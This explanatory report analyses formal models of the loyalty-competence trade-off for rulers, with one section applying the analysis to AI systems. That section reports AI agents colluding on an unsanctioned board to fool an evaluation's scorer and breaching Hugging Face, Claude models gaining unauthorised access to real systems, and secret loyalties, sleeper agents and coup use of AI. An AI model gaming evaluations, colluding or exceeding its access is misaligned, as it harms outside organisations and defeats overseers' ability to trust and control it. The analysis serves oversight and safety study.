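# How External Threats Affect a Ruler's Choice Between Capable and Trusted Subordinates, Human and AI

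## The choice between an able subordinate and a safe one

A ruler, meaning the person or small group that holds power or is trying to seize it, has to delegate work to subordinates such as ministers, generals, police chiefs and, increasingly, AI systems. The ruler wants each of them to be both competent and loyal. Competence is how much a subordinate improves the ruler's chance of defeating a threat. Loyalty is a subordinate's disposition to serve the ruler even when betrayal would benefit the subordinate. Subordinates don't always have both qualities, and a dictator who chooses badly between the two can lose his life as well as his office.

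Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman, commanded armies for the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II in the Thirty Years' War. He raised a huge army, largely on his own credit, and won battles with it. In 1630 Ferdinand dismissed him under pressure from German princes who feared his power. The next year a Swedish army crushed the emperor's main field army at Breitenfeld, and Ferdinand called Wallenstein back with wider powers. By early 1634 the Swedish king was dead, Wallenstein was negotiating with the enemy on his own account, and Ferdinand had ordered his capture, dead or alive. Officers from Wallenstein's own army killed him that February.

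Ferdinand's problem is called the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Rulers try to escape this dilemma by coup-proofing, which means taking measures that make a coup harder, such as promoting loyalists, splitting commands or building a second armed force to watch the first. These measures often reduce fighting power. A president's cousin promoted for his loyalty may be a poor tactician, and two armies that spy on each other will probably coordinate badly in a war.

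Many people suppose that a ruler can keep a loyal but mediocre subordinate in peacetime but must choose an able one when an enemy threatens. A newer version of this idea concerns AI races, in which each side expects to lose power or security if the other gets more capable AI first. On this view, that pressure would lead would-be autocrats to deploy the most capable systems available before anyone could confirm whom those systems serve.

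From here on, an external threat is any danger from outside the government that could remove the ruler, and it can be foreign or domestic. A foreign threat comes from another state, as in a war or a military rivalry. A domestic threat comes from inside the country, through mass unrest, rebellion, or rival members of the elite. Evidence that wars lead rulers to promote better generals would not show whether riots do the same.

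### A rule for choosing

Writing down the ruler's odds is one way to test the intuition about danger. The rule below is a simplification made for this report and is not taken from a published model.

Suppose the ruler cares only about staying in power and must pick one of two subordinates. The safe one never betrays him but is weaker, and with that one he survives with probability s0. With the able one he survives with probability s1, which is higher, provided the able one stays loyal. The able one betrays him with probability d, and betrayal always succeeds. His overall chance with the able subordinate is then (1 − d) × s1, so he prefers ability when

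(1 − d) × s1 > s0

or, rearranged, when d is below 1 − s0/s1. That last expression is the highest risk of betrayal he should accept. Three sets of made-up numbers show how it behaves.

| Situation | s0 (safe) | s1 (able and loyal) | s1/s0 | Highest acceptable d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.03 | about 3% |
| A threat that ability can defeat | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 50% |
| A threat that overwhelms both | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.10 | about 9% |

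Whether a ruler should appoint an able general with a 20% chance of turning traitor depends on the threat. In calm times, the ruler's chance of survival is 0.78 with this general and 0.95 with the dull loyalist, so he should choose the loyalist. Against the beatable threat, he should choose the general, who raises his chance of survival from 0.40 to 0.64. Against the overwhelming threat, his chance is 0.088 with the general and 0.10 with the loyalist. Although the ruler is in desperate trouble, he should still choose the loyalist, because the general's greater ability barely improves the odds against the threat and the general might betray him.

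Danger increases down the table, while the acceptable risk of betrayal rises and then falls. The choice depends on the ratio s1/s0, which is how many times better the ruler's odds are with the able subordinate, and this ratio can be close to one even when the danger is great. The common claim that danger favours ability therefore holds only when ability can do something about the danger.

A threat can also change d, which the table holds fixed. Most of the academic disagreement is about this second complication. The threat may give a general a bigger army and a foreign buyer for his services, or it may give him good reason to keep his master in place, and formal models differ on which effect is larger. If the beatable threat raises the general's chance of treachery from 20% to 60%, the ruler's chances with him fall from 0.64 to 0.32, and the loyalist at 0.40 becomes the better choice again,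 even though ability is as useful as before.

The rule ignores the possibility that betrayal fails. If the ruler survives an attempt with probability b, his chance of survival with the able subordinate becomes (1 − d) × s1 + d × b. Coup-proofing changes these terms. A palace guard raises b and a divided command lowers d, but either may also lower s1. Suppose, for the beatable threat and with b back at zero, that splitting the army cuts d from 40% to 10% but also cuts s1 from 0.80 to 0.60. The ruler's chance of survival rises from 0.48 to 0.54. If the split instead cut s1 to 0.50, his chance would fall to 0.45, and he should leave the army whole. The rule also treats all ways of losing power as equal, although a ruler would care whether he faced exile or execution.

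### What disloyalty means for an AI system

The same arithmetic applies to an AI system, but d has to cover different things. A general betrays because of ambition, money, fear or conviction. With AI there are at least three possibilities, with different causes and probably different remedies.

An AI subordinate may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its deployer did not intend, and it may behave well until it has the means to act on them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, considers a coup leader who unknowingly relies on misaligned systems. The coup might well succeed for a time, until the systems took power themselves. Forethought is less worried about obviously misaligned systems, since fewer people would try to stage a coup with them. A ruler should therefore worry about misaligned systems that look loyal.

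The system may also obey someone other than the ruler. Its developer trains it and writes the rules it follows, so if the developer answers to a foreign government, the system might too. An outsider could also steal control of the system. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that a country with a strong lead in cyber offence could hack many military AI systems at once and disable them or use them in a coup.

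Forethought recommends that developers build AI systems that follow the law and refuse to assist with coups. A would-be autocrat would see a refusal at the decisive moment as betrayal, though nearly everyone else would think the system had worked as it should. Loyalty here means loyalty to the ruler, and it is not assumed to be good.

The remaining possibility is that an insider plants a secret loyalty in an AI system. 80,000 Hours compares such systems to human spies, because they appear to behave as intended while furthering someone else's ends. Forethought thinks officials or foreign adversaries could introduce a secret loyalty, but that the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest danger. A chief executive whose staff consists mostly of obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would design its successors the same way, and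 a military might eventually buy one of these systems. Forethought concedes that careful testing would probably precede any military deployment, but expects secret loyalties to be very hard to detect if the developer is far ahead of the bodies that oversee it. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they can act on it.

An AI system also differs from a general in how its disloyalty spreads. A treacherous general has to recruit colonels, any of whom may report him. But Forethought points out that a whole AI workforce may derive from a few systems, so compromising those would compromise the entire workforce. A ruler could buy from several independent suppliers, which would work somewhat like dividing a military command. Forethought also recommends using several suppliers, but its aim is to protect democracies from their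 leaders.

Forethought's main worry is that AI could ease the ruler's problem rather than worsen it. A ruler has to keep earning the allegiance of human soldiers and officials, but developers could make an AI workforce unwaveringly loyal to one person. If a ruler could obtain such a system and be sure of its loyalty, d would be close to zero, s1 would be high, and the guardianship dilemma would be gone. The main difficulty is being sure, because the most capable systems today are unverified, meaning that nobody has reliably confirmed, or can yet confirm, their loyalty to their deployer.

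### What developers can confirm today

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was running them through a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did and why. It was written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research. According to a summary of the same title by one of the three (Greenblatt, 2026), between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the evaluation, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

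The most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning was to find out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, so it would be a mistake to call this a mutiny. The inquiry's terms also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the breach went. Still, the agents did something their developer plainly did not want, at scale and over several days, for a goal as small as a test score. Keeping agents apart, which is the software equivalent of splitting an army, failed here without help from any outside enemy.

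Anthropic has had the same trouble as OpenAI. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, which partly excuses them. Even so, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed such incidents on poor operational security and on two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four cases. A much wider search of some 481 million transcripts found no others as bad, which is real evidence that such behaviour is rare, at least in the forms the search could detect.

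A ruler would also want to know about rarer and worse behaviour than this, for which developers have to rely on indirect evidence. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic concluded that severe, pervasive misalignment it didn't know about was "very unlikely". It also rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, the category closest to a planted loyalty, as low. Four lines of evidence support the claim about unknown misalignment: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, the details of how the company trained these models, and direct assessment of them. Anthropic thought each of these showed only that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. That is legitimate, but the argument is weaker if one problem, such as a model's ability to recognise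 when it is being tested, could undermine several of the four at once. Anthropic lists such awareness among the report's limitations. According to a security blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's overall risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then reviewed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. It drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted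 the review, though it did neither.

The review rated the risk as low mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In terms of the rule above, the subordinate seemed safe largely because it wasn't yet able enough to do great damage. A ruler who wants the most capable system he can get gives up that reassurance. He will also usually know less about the system than its developer does, unless he controls the developer.

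It would help to have a better measure of how likely a more powerful AI system is to work against human control, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have yet to settle on one. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra, who also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, calls the science of such risks nascent at best.

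The rule can give a rough estimate of how much risk a ruler should accept while waiting for a loyalty test. In the case of the beatable threat, suppose an AI system is equally likely to be completely loyal or to have an 80% chance of betraying him. The average d is 40%, so deploying the system immediately gives him a 0.48 chance of survival, compared with 0.40 without it. With a perfect test, half the time he would learn that the system is loyal and have a 0.80 chance of survival, and half the time he would reject it and keep his 0.40 chance, for an average of 0.60. Waiting for the test is worthwhile if he has at least an 80% chance of surviving the wait, because 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. If his chance of surviving the wait is lower, he does better to deploy the system untested. An unreliable test justifies less delay than a perfect one, and there is no reason to wait for a test that reveals nothing.

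## Models in which danger makes rulers prefer loyalty

The rule in the previous section took as given d, the chance that the able subordinate betrays the ruler. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains what might determine that chance. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, calls theirs the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. The model's main idea is that an able subordinate is dangerous because he knows when betrayal will work.

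### The dictator, the vizier and the enemy

An enemy wants to overthrow a dictator. With probability q the enemy is strong, and will succeed unless the dictator takes precautions, which cost C. If the enemy is weak, the dictator survives anyway and any precautions are wasted. The dictator can't tell which enemy he faces, so he hires a vizier to find out.

Competence here means only how well the vizier judges the enemy, measured by a number θ between 0 and 1. He always recognises a strong enemy as strong. He recognises a weak enemy as weak with probability θ, and otherwise mistakes it for a strong one. A vizier with θ = 0 therefore judges every enemy to be strong.

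After an alarm, the vizier ought to have the dictator take precautions, but the enemy offers him a bribe to do nothing. If the vizier accepts and the enemy is strong, the dictator falls and the vizier collects the bribe. If the enemy is weak, the dictator survives and punishes the vizier.

Suppose q is 50% and a vizier caught in treason ends up with nothing. A perfect judge who sees a strong enemy knows that betrayal will succeed, so he will accept any bribe above his wage. A vizier with θ = 0.5 raises the alarm 75% of the time, but the enemy is strong in only two-thirds of those cases, so he needs a bribe of 1.5 times his wage to risk betrayal. A vizier with θ = 0 learns nothing from his alarm and needs a bribe of twice his wage.

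Harsher punishment would make the two poorer judges demand more to betray the dictator, because he might survive and punish them. It would not change what the perfect judge demands, because he would betray only a dictator who was going to lose power and so could not punish him.

Danger makes the problem worse. If q rises to 80%, the price of the vizier with θ = 0 falls from 2 to 1.25 times his wage, because the vizier now has good reason to think the enemy will win. The dictator would still prefer not to hire a completely incompetent vizier, because such a vizier would have him pay for precautions against every weak enemy.

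### The best level of competence

Let A be the enemy's maximum resources, and so the largest bribe the enemy could ever pay. Egorov and Sonin's formula for the competence that suits the dictator best is

θ* = 1 − (√(Aq/C) − q)/(1 − q)

It comes from balancing the harm from false alarms against the cost of keeping the vizier loyal. One way to rebuild it is to assume that the enemy's offer is equally likely to be any sum between zero and A, that the dictator values power at Y, and that he pays the vizier a wage w unless the vizier betrays him. The vizier is alarmed with probability m = q + (1 − θ)(1 − q), which is higher for a duller vizier.

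After an alarm the enemy is strong with probability q/m. The vizier therefore stays loyal if the offer is below wm/q, which happens with probability L = wm/(qA). The dictator's expected payoff is

Y × (1 − q(1 − L)) − C × m × L − w × (1 − m + mL)

The first term is the value of power times the chance of keeping it. The other two are the expected cost of precautions and the expected wage bill. Substituting for L gives

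(1 − q)Y + wm × [1 + Y/A − mC/(qA) − 1/m − wm/(qA)]

The product wm determines how loyal the vizier is. For any given wm, the dictator minimizes mC/(qA) + 1/m. As alarms become more frequent, the first term grows and the second shrinks, because a vizier who is less sure of himself stays loyal for less pay. The sum is smallest when m = √(Aq/C), and converting m back to θ gives the formula.

In Proposition 2 of the paper, the best θ falls when the enemy is more likely to be strong or has more money for bribes, and rises when precautions cost more. Under the formula, the result for q holds whenever C, the cost of precautions, is below A, but it can reverse if C is far enough above A. The table sets A at 10 and Y at 14.

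| Chance of a strong enemy (q) | Cost of precautions (C) | How often the vizier is alarmed (m) | Best competence (θ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 0.55 | 6 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 6.5 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

With C at 6, the dictator wants a less competent vizier as the danger grows, and at q = 0.60 he wants one with no competence at all. But a threatening neighbour may also make precautions more expensive, which makes false alarms more harmful and good judgement more valuable. If a war scare raised q from 0.50 to 0.55 and C from 6 to 6.5, the dictator's preferred level of competence would be about 0.18, almost the same as before. So even the model that people cite for the claim that weak dictators hire incompetent subordinates doesn't predict that every threat favours loyalty.

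Egorov and Sonin assume that Y is smaller than A, meaning that power is worth less to the dictator than the enemy could spend on a bribe. In the reconstruction above, however, the dictator pays a positive wage only if 1 + Y/A is greater than 2/m. Since m can't exceed 1, this requires Y to be larger than A. The published assumption therefore doesn't seem to allow a positive wage and a competence between 0 and 1 at the same time. It may be a slip, or the reconstruction may miss some feature of the original. The directions of the effects don't depend on this assumption, because Y does not appear in the formula for θ*.

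Even with Y at 14, the example is strange. At q = 0.50 and C = 6, the alarmed vizier stays loyal only about one time in ten, and the dictator's payoff is about 7.05. He could get 14 − 6 = 8 by taking precautions every time without asking anyone, so the example makes sense only if precautions have to go through the vizier. In a 2013 Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the model's two inventors called it a "toy model" and compared it to the models of the atom used in high school physics courses. That seems about right, since the model can show the direction of an effect but shouldn't be used to estimate its size.

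### Repression and rising stakes

In the 2011 formula, the value of power has no effect on the vizier's competence. In the reconstruction, this is because a dictator with more to lose raises the vizier's pay. A dictator who can't do that has to find loyalty some other way. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) fixes both the wage w and the punishment π in advance, which makes the value of power central.

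The vizier is now a lieutenant, and his signal works as before. The smallest reward from the ruler's challenger that would tempt him after an alarm is

w + (1 − θ) × ((1 − q)/q) × (w + π)

For a perfect judge, the second part is zero, so the price equals his wage, however severe the punishment. The ruler does not know what the challenger can offer. He chooses θ, setting it lower when he is more likely to be vulnerable, when losing power would be worse for him, or when precautions require few resources.

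The appendix gives an equation for the ruler's best choice, which shows how the first of these effects works. Whenever the best level of competence is above zero, the ruler wants his lieutenant to be equally confident after an alarm, whatever q is. As q rises, he therefore chooses a less competent lieutenant, just enough to offset what the lieutenant can infer from the general level of danger. If, for example, the best compromise is a lieutenant who is 80% sure the alarm is real, a q of 0.50 requires a θ of 0.75. At q = 0.60, the lieutenant starts out more worried, so θ has to drop to 0.625. At q = 0.80, he is 80% sure before he has looked at anything, and θ drops to zero.

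A ruler who represses the opposition faces fewer challenges but has much more to lose if he is overthrown. The winner would have strong reason to repress him in turn, since a man known for repression would be dangerous if he returned to power. The ruler therefore picks more loyal and less competent subordinates.

Egorov and Sonin show that there is always an equilibrium in which every winner represses every loser. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. If being repressed is bad enough and repression doesn't work too well, there can also be a peaceful equilibrium, in which nobody represses. Rulers in the peaceful equilibrium choose subordinates at least as competent as those chosen in the repressive one. As evidence that losers can survive and return, Egorov and Sonin note that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held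 the office more than once.

This matters for external threats because enemies differ in how they treat a defeated ruler. An enemy who wants a border province should affect the choice of subordinates less than one who wants to execute the ruler, even if both are equally likely to win. An offer of safe exile might lead a dictator to appoint more capable ministers. These are inferences from the model, in which the challenger is a domestic rival, not a foreign state.

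Egorov and Sonin mention a counter-example to their account, which implies that an ageing autocrat should rely more on loyalists. Francisco Franco, the Spanish dictator, brought in competent reformers in 1957–59. He then stayed in power until 1975, so he may not have felt much danger of losing it.

### Whether competence should include winning

In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), political scientists Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev accept the assumption that a subordinate knows more about the threat than the ruler does, which they find plausible and prefer to others in the literature. But they object to the 2011 definition of competence because it has nothing to do with defeating the enemy. They argue that if a bad vizier made the enemy more likely to win, a ruler would care much less about saving money on him.

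The objection is a good one, and the 2023 model shows why it matters. In that model, a ruler is more likely to lose power if his lieutenant is more competent. Precautions always work if someone takes them, so the least competent lieutenant is the safest, and competence is useful only for avoiding needless expense. This makes the model poorly suited to describing a war minister.

Suppose a ruler facing an enemy who is certainly strong must choose between two generals. The dull one never betrays him, and the able one does so 20% of the time. If precautions always work, the ruler survives with probability 1 under the dull general and 0.8 under the able one. If precautions instead work half the time under the dull general and 90% of the time under the able one, the ruler survives with probability 0.5 under the dull general and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 under the able one, so he should choose the able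 one. If the enemy is strong only with probability q, the dull general's advantage in the first case is q × 0.2, and the able general's advantage in the second is q × 0.22. A higher q widens the gap in both cases, so greater danger can push the ruler towards ability when competence helps to win.

The same feature makes it harder to apply the 2023 model to Putin. Egorov and Sonin write that less competent subordinates make a fatal policy mistake more likely. But the only fatal mistake in their model is leaving a real threat unanswered, and less competent subordinates make that rarer because they can't be sure enough to betray the ruler. They do make expensive action against a nonexistent threat more common. The invasion of Ukraine could be an example, but the model doesn't explain how such an action would bring the ruler down, which was supposed to be the puzzle.

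McMahon and Slantchev also argue that competence is "free" to a ruler, while soldiers and equipment are not. They say he should hire the more competent officer and give him fewer troops, since an incompetent one will waste a large budget. This argument is less convincing against Egorov and Sonin's 2011 model, where competence isn't free because a vizier with better judgment needs higher pay to stay loyal. Cutting the vizier's budget also wouldn't make him less dangerous, because he harms the ruler by keeping quiet.

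The definition in these models suits some jobs much better than others. A spy chief or political adviser is valuable mainly for what he knows and can ruin a ruler by withholding it, so a ruler choosing one has reason to worry about the problem Egorov and Sonin describe. Their result is a poor guide to choosing the man who will command the army once the warning has arrived.

### Subordinates with somewhere else to go

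A subordinate who expects to do well under the next ruler may be disloyal even without a bribe. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models a dictator whose chance of survival depends on how loyal his subordinate chooses to be. The subordinate also has a job to do, such as running the economy, and competence means skill at that job. When the dictator falls, his successor may hire a subordinate who is out of work.

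A made-up example shows why an able minister can be less loyal than a dull one. Suppose a ministry is worth 10 to whoever holds it. After a change of ruler, an able minister has an 80% chance of getting his post back and a dull one has a 20% chance. If the ruler falls, the able minister loses 2 on average and the dull minister loses 8, so the dull one will fight much harder to keep the ruler in power.

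Zakharov finds that dictators who care about economic performance hire more competent subordinates and lose power sooner. Dictators hire incompetents more often when competence benefits them less or when they put more weight on the future. The published summary of the results does not mention changes in external threat, so applying the results to such changes takes some guesswork. A war in which good economic management is valuable should make ability more attractive to the ruler. So might a crisis that makes the ruler stop caring about the distant future, since rulers who care more about the future have more reason to prefer loyalty.

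Who would take over also matters, so two equally dangerous threats could have different effects on whom the ruler can trust. A rival from the same elite will need a finance minister and may well keep the current one, but a revolutionary movement might shoot him. If an able minister would fare as badly as a dull one under the new regime, he has just as much reason to defend the present ruler, and Zakharov's trade-off should weaken or disappear.

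In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, the political scientist Jack Paine applies a related idea to armies, which can betray a dictator either by staging a coup or by failing to stop an uprising. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to save the ruler.

Election campaigns face a milder version of the same problem. *La Cordata* (Dessein and Garicano, 2025) models two campaign teams whose talented members can leave for better jobs after bad news, as key members of Newt Gingrich's presidential campaign did in June 2011. Loyalty is worth most when the race is close. In a sufficiently lopsided race, both sides hire for talent. The leader who is ahead has little reason to fear departures. The leader who is behind will probably lose after bad news whoever stays, so he hires the people who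 will do best if the news is good.

Dessein and Garicano point out that their result differs from Egorov and Sonin's, in which a dictator who is weak relative to his enemy chooses a less competent vizier. The results differ because a campaign manager who quits does little harm to a candidate who would have lost anyway, while a vizier who ignores a strong enemy causes a defeat that precautions would have prevented. Whether a desperate ruler should risk appointing a talented subordinate depends on which kind of disloyalty he has to fear, and a dictator usually has to fear both.

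### When the subordinate wants the throne

In Egorov and Sonin's models, a treacherous subordinate helps someone else take power, but in a model by Zhaotian Luo, Spencer Pantoja and Scott Gehlbach, he may try to seize it himself. Gehlbach explains that he and his coauthors, unlike Egorov and Sonin, do not assume that the ruler has a vizier. The ruler meets a possible agent of random competence and decides whether to recruit him. If the agent later takes over, he has to make the same decision about an agent of his own.

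*Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo, 2025) treats the bargain between a dictator and his right-hand man as an informal deal, since no court will enforce it. If the dictator breaks his word, the agent can punish him by attempting a coup. Because a dictator may treat a resignation as treason and have the agent imprisoned or killed, the agent often can't hope to work for someone else, as Zakharov's minister could, and a coup may be his only way out.

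In this model, a more competent agent produces more wealth for the ruler but is also a greater coup threat. A later summary of the work, in the American Economic Association's conference programme *Models of Autocracy* (2026), adds that a competent agent is better at preventing coups once in power. He can therefore expect to rule for longer, which makes seizing power more tempting.

The ruler must share enough wealth to keep his agent content, and must share more with an able one. Gehlbach illustrates the model's results with three historical cases. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man during his eight-year rule. The model predicts this when a ruler is too incompetent to be confident of winning a struggle with his deputy, or when the riches of office are very large. Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov represents the usual compromise, an agent who is neither too incompetent nor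 too competent. Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic, could rely on the very able İsmet İnönü because he was so able himself. Gehlbach regards such partnerships as exceptions. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they could have been chosen to fit its results.

The model has no outside enemy, so it makes no direct prediction about external threats. But because large rewards of office make an agent more dangerous in the model, a war that emptied the treasury might make it safer to employ a capable one. A foreign patron who paid for the war might have the opposite effect. An agent who seized power during an attack would also still have to survive the attack, which is the starting point of McMahon and Slantchev's model.

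## Models in which danger makes able subordinates safer

A general who overthrows his ruler during a war must then fight that war himself. Egorov and Sonin's vizier avoids this problem because he betrays the ruler, for payment, to an enemy who then takes over the country. The general in McMahon and Slantchev's model wants power for himself and would have to defend it. Their model describes the external threat only by its size, T.

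### Why a larger threat deters a coup

The ruler picks a general and gives him an army. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and then the threat arrives. Whoever holds the army has to fight the threat, so if a coup has failed, the ruler leads the army himself.

The general has competence k and resources m, so his strength is km. The ruler's competence and the forces guarding him both equal 1. In any fight, each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength. The general therefore wins a coup with probability km/(km + 1) and beats a threat of strength T with probability km/(km + T).

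A loyal general who beats the threat gets b, his benefit from the present regime. A general who takes power and then beats the threat gets 1. If he loses either fight, he gets nothing. A coup also costs him c, whether or not it succeeds. His expected payoffs are

loyalty: b × km/(km + T)

coup: km/(km + 1) × km/(km + T) − c

He stays loyal if the first is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (km + T) and rearranging gives the condition

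T ≥ (km/c) × [km/(km + 1) − (b + c)]

The table works this out for m = 1, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1.

| General's competence (k) | Chance that a coup succeeds | Smallest threat that keeps him loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 67% | about 5.3 |

Abler generals are harder to deter from staging a coup, but a large enough external threat deters any of them. When the threat is 2, the general with k = 2 expects 0.15 from loyalty and 0.23 from a coup, so he rebels. When the threat is 8, he expects 0.06 from loyalty and 0.03 from a coup, so he stays loyal. The larger threat reduces what he can win either way, but a coup still subtracts the same amount from his payoff.

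The deterrent depends entirely on that cost. If c were zero, the general would rebel whenever his chance of success exceeded b, however large the threat T. With c at 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would take a threat of about 71 to keep the same general loyal. McMahon and Slantchev think c is partly a product of institutions, so a ruler can raise it, though it's unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI system.

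Two other assumptions help the ruler. One is that the general can't make a deal with the enemy, as Wallenstein tried to. The other is that he fights the enemy equally well whether or not he has taken power, so a coup never improves the country's chances. A real officer may believe that the ruler is losing the war and that he could win it himself, and then a bigger threat gives him a better reason to rebel.

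McMahon and Slantchev's own examples are awkward for their model because the threats existed before the coups and didn't prevent them. Soldiers overthrew Mali's president, Amadou Toumani Touré, in March 2012, and the new leaders still had to face the Tuareg rebellion he had been fighting. Syria had at least eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970, and its relations with Israel stayed tense throughout. Both cases do support the assumption that threats outlive rulers. Perhaps the threats were too small to prevent the coups, or the rulers misjudged them, but either explanation is hard to check after the fact.

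### The ruler wants the ablest general at every level of danger

In this model, the ruler picks the most capable general available whether the threat is moderate or enormous, and controls the risk through the general's resources and the group he comes from.

This is because only the product of k and m matters. A general with k = 2 and half an army is as strong as one with k = 1 and a whole army, both against the enemy and against the ruler, but he costs half as much.

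The threat does change how large an army the general gets. If loyalty were no concern, the ruler would choose m to maximise his chance of survival minus the cost of the army, km/(km + T) − m, which gives a strength of √(kT) − T. McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs for a general with k = 16, b = 0.25 and c = 0.30. Against a threat of 1, the ruler would like this general to have a strength of 3, but the general would rebel with anything above 2.19, so the ruler holds him to 2.19 and survives with probability 69% instead of 75%. Against a threat of 4, the ruler wants a strength of 4, and he can allow it because the general would stay loyal with up to 4.48. The ruler no longer has to weaken his own army, but he is still much worse off than against the smaller threat, because his chance of survival is only 50%.

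The one exception to the rule about competence is that a ruler facing a very small threat, below 1 on the model's scale, may do without a general. McMahon and Slantchev set this case aside as unrealistic.

The other way to manage the risk is to recruit people who do well under the present regime. For the general with k = 2 in the table above, raising b from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the threat needed to keep him loyal from 5.3 to 1.3. At b = 0.6 he is loyal with no threat. A ruler therefore has more reason to give better weapons to a privileged general. When Syria received advanced T-72 tanks, they went first to units whose commanders came from the Assad family or its Alawite sect.

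McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the trade-off between loyalty and competence is a "false choice", provided that the privileged group contains able people. They consider this likely because privilege often brings better schooling, but that assumption seems optimistic for a small sect or a single family. Suppose the ablest insider has k = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the ablest outsider has k = 2 and b = 0.3, c is 0.1 for both, and the treasury can't afford an m above 1. The insider would stay loyal with the whole army at any level of threat.

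Against a threat of 2, the ruler can trust the outsider only with a strength of 1.26. The insider, with a strength of 1.5, gives the ruler a 43% chance of survival, compared with 39% under the outsider. Against a threat of 6, the outsider would be loyal even with the whole army, and he becomes the better choice, giving the ruler a 25% chance compared with 20% under the insider. So when talent among the privileged is scarce and money is short, the model again produces the familiar pattern in which rulers prefer loyalists until danger rises, then turn to talent. McMahon and Slantchev deliberately leave out a budget limit so that poverty can't explain a small army, but many real rulers face one.

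### When only the general knows how large the threat is

A ruler who knows the size of the threat never suffers a coup in this model, because he never gives a general enough to make a coup worthwhile. But real coups are common, and McMahon and Slantchev attribute them to generals knowing more about the enemy than rulers do.

Suppose again that the general has k = 16, and that the threat is either 1 or 4 and only he knows which. The ruler can ensure the general's loyalty in either case by giving him a strength of 2.19, but if the threat is 4, the ruler then survives with probability 35% instead of 50%.

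The ruler can instead gamble on a strength of 4. If the threat is 4, this works as before. If it is only 1, the general rebels, because he knows he can beat it easily and, at that strength, only a threat of at least 3.3 would keep him loyal. The ruler then survives only if the coup fails (a 20% chance) and he goes on to beat the threat while commanding the army himself (also a 20% chance), so his overall chance of survival is 4%.

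If the ruler must choose between these two armies and cares only about survival, he should gamble only if he is at least 82% sure that the threat is large. The model also includes the cost of the army, which raises the figure to about 96%. Even a ruler who gambles usually makes the army slightly smaller in case he is wrong, so he risks a coup and may also have too few troops to meet a large threat.

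McMahon and Slantchev's general turns on the ruler when the enemy is weaker than the ruler supposes, so the ruler's worst mistake is to overestimate the enemy. Egorov and Sonin's vizier also knows more than the ruler, but he betrays him when the enemy is strong. Choosing a less intelligent vizier makes the ruler safer. Choosing a less intelligent general does not, and the ruler should instead look for better information about the enemy. An independent intelligence service would reduce the danger from the general if the ruler could trust its chief.

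McMahon and Slantchev expect coups to be most likely after long periods of peace, less likely during crises, and least likely in long wars. In a long peace, threats are hypothetical, so the ruler and the military can come to disagree about them. A crisis gives both some evidence about the threat, and a war gives them much more.

### Loyalty after the threat has gone

If fear of an enemy keeps a general loyal, victory is dangerous for the ruler. The general with k = 2 and a full army stays loyal only if the threat is at least 5.3. Suppose he defeats a threat of 6, and the largest remaining threat is 1. The ruler then has to cut the general's army in half to be safe. A general who expects this has a good reason to rebel before the cuts.

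This last step goes beyond the published model, in which the ruler hands out resources once and the game ends when someone has faced the threat. But McMahon and Slantchev write that the sudden end of a threat could put a regime in grave danger, and that a ruler might therefore prefer to keep a conflict going. They suggest this could help explain why some rulers cultivate rivalries.

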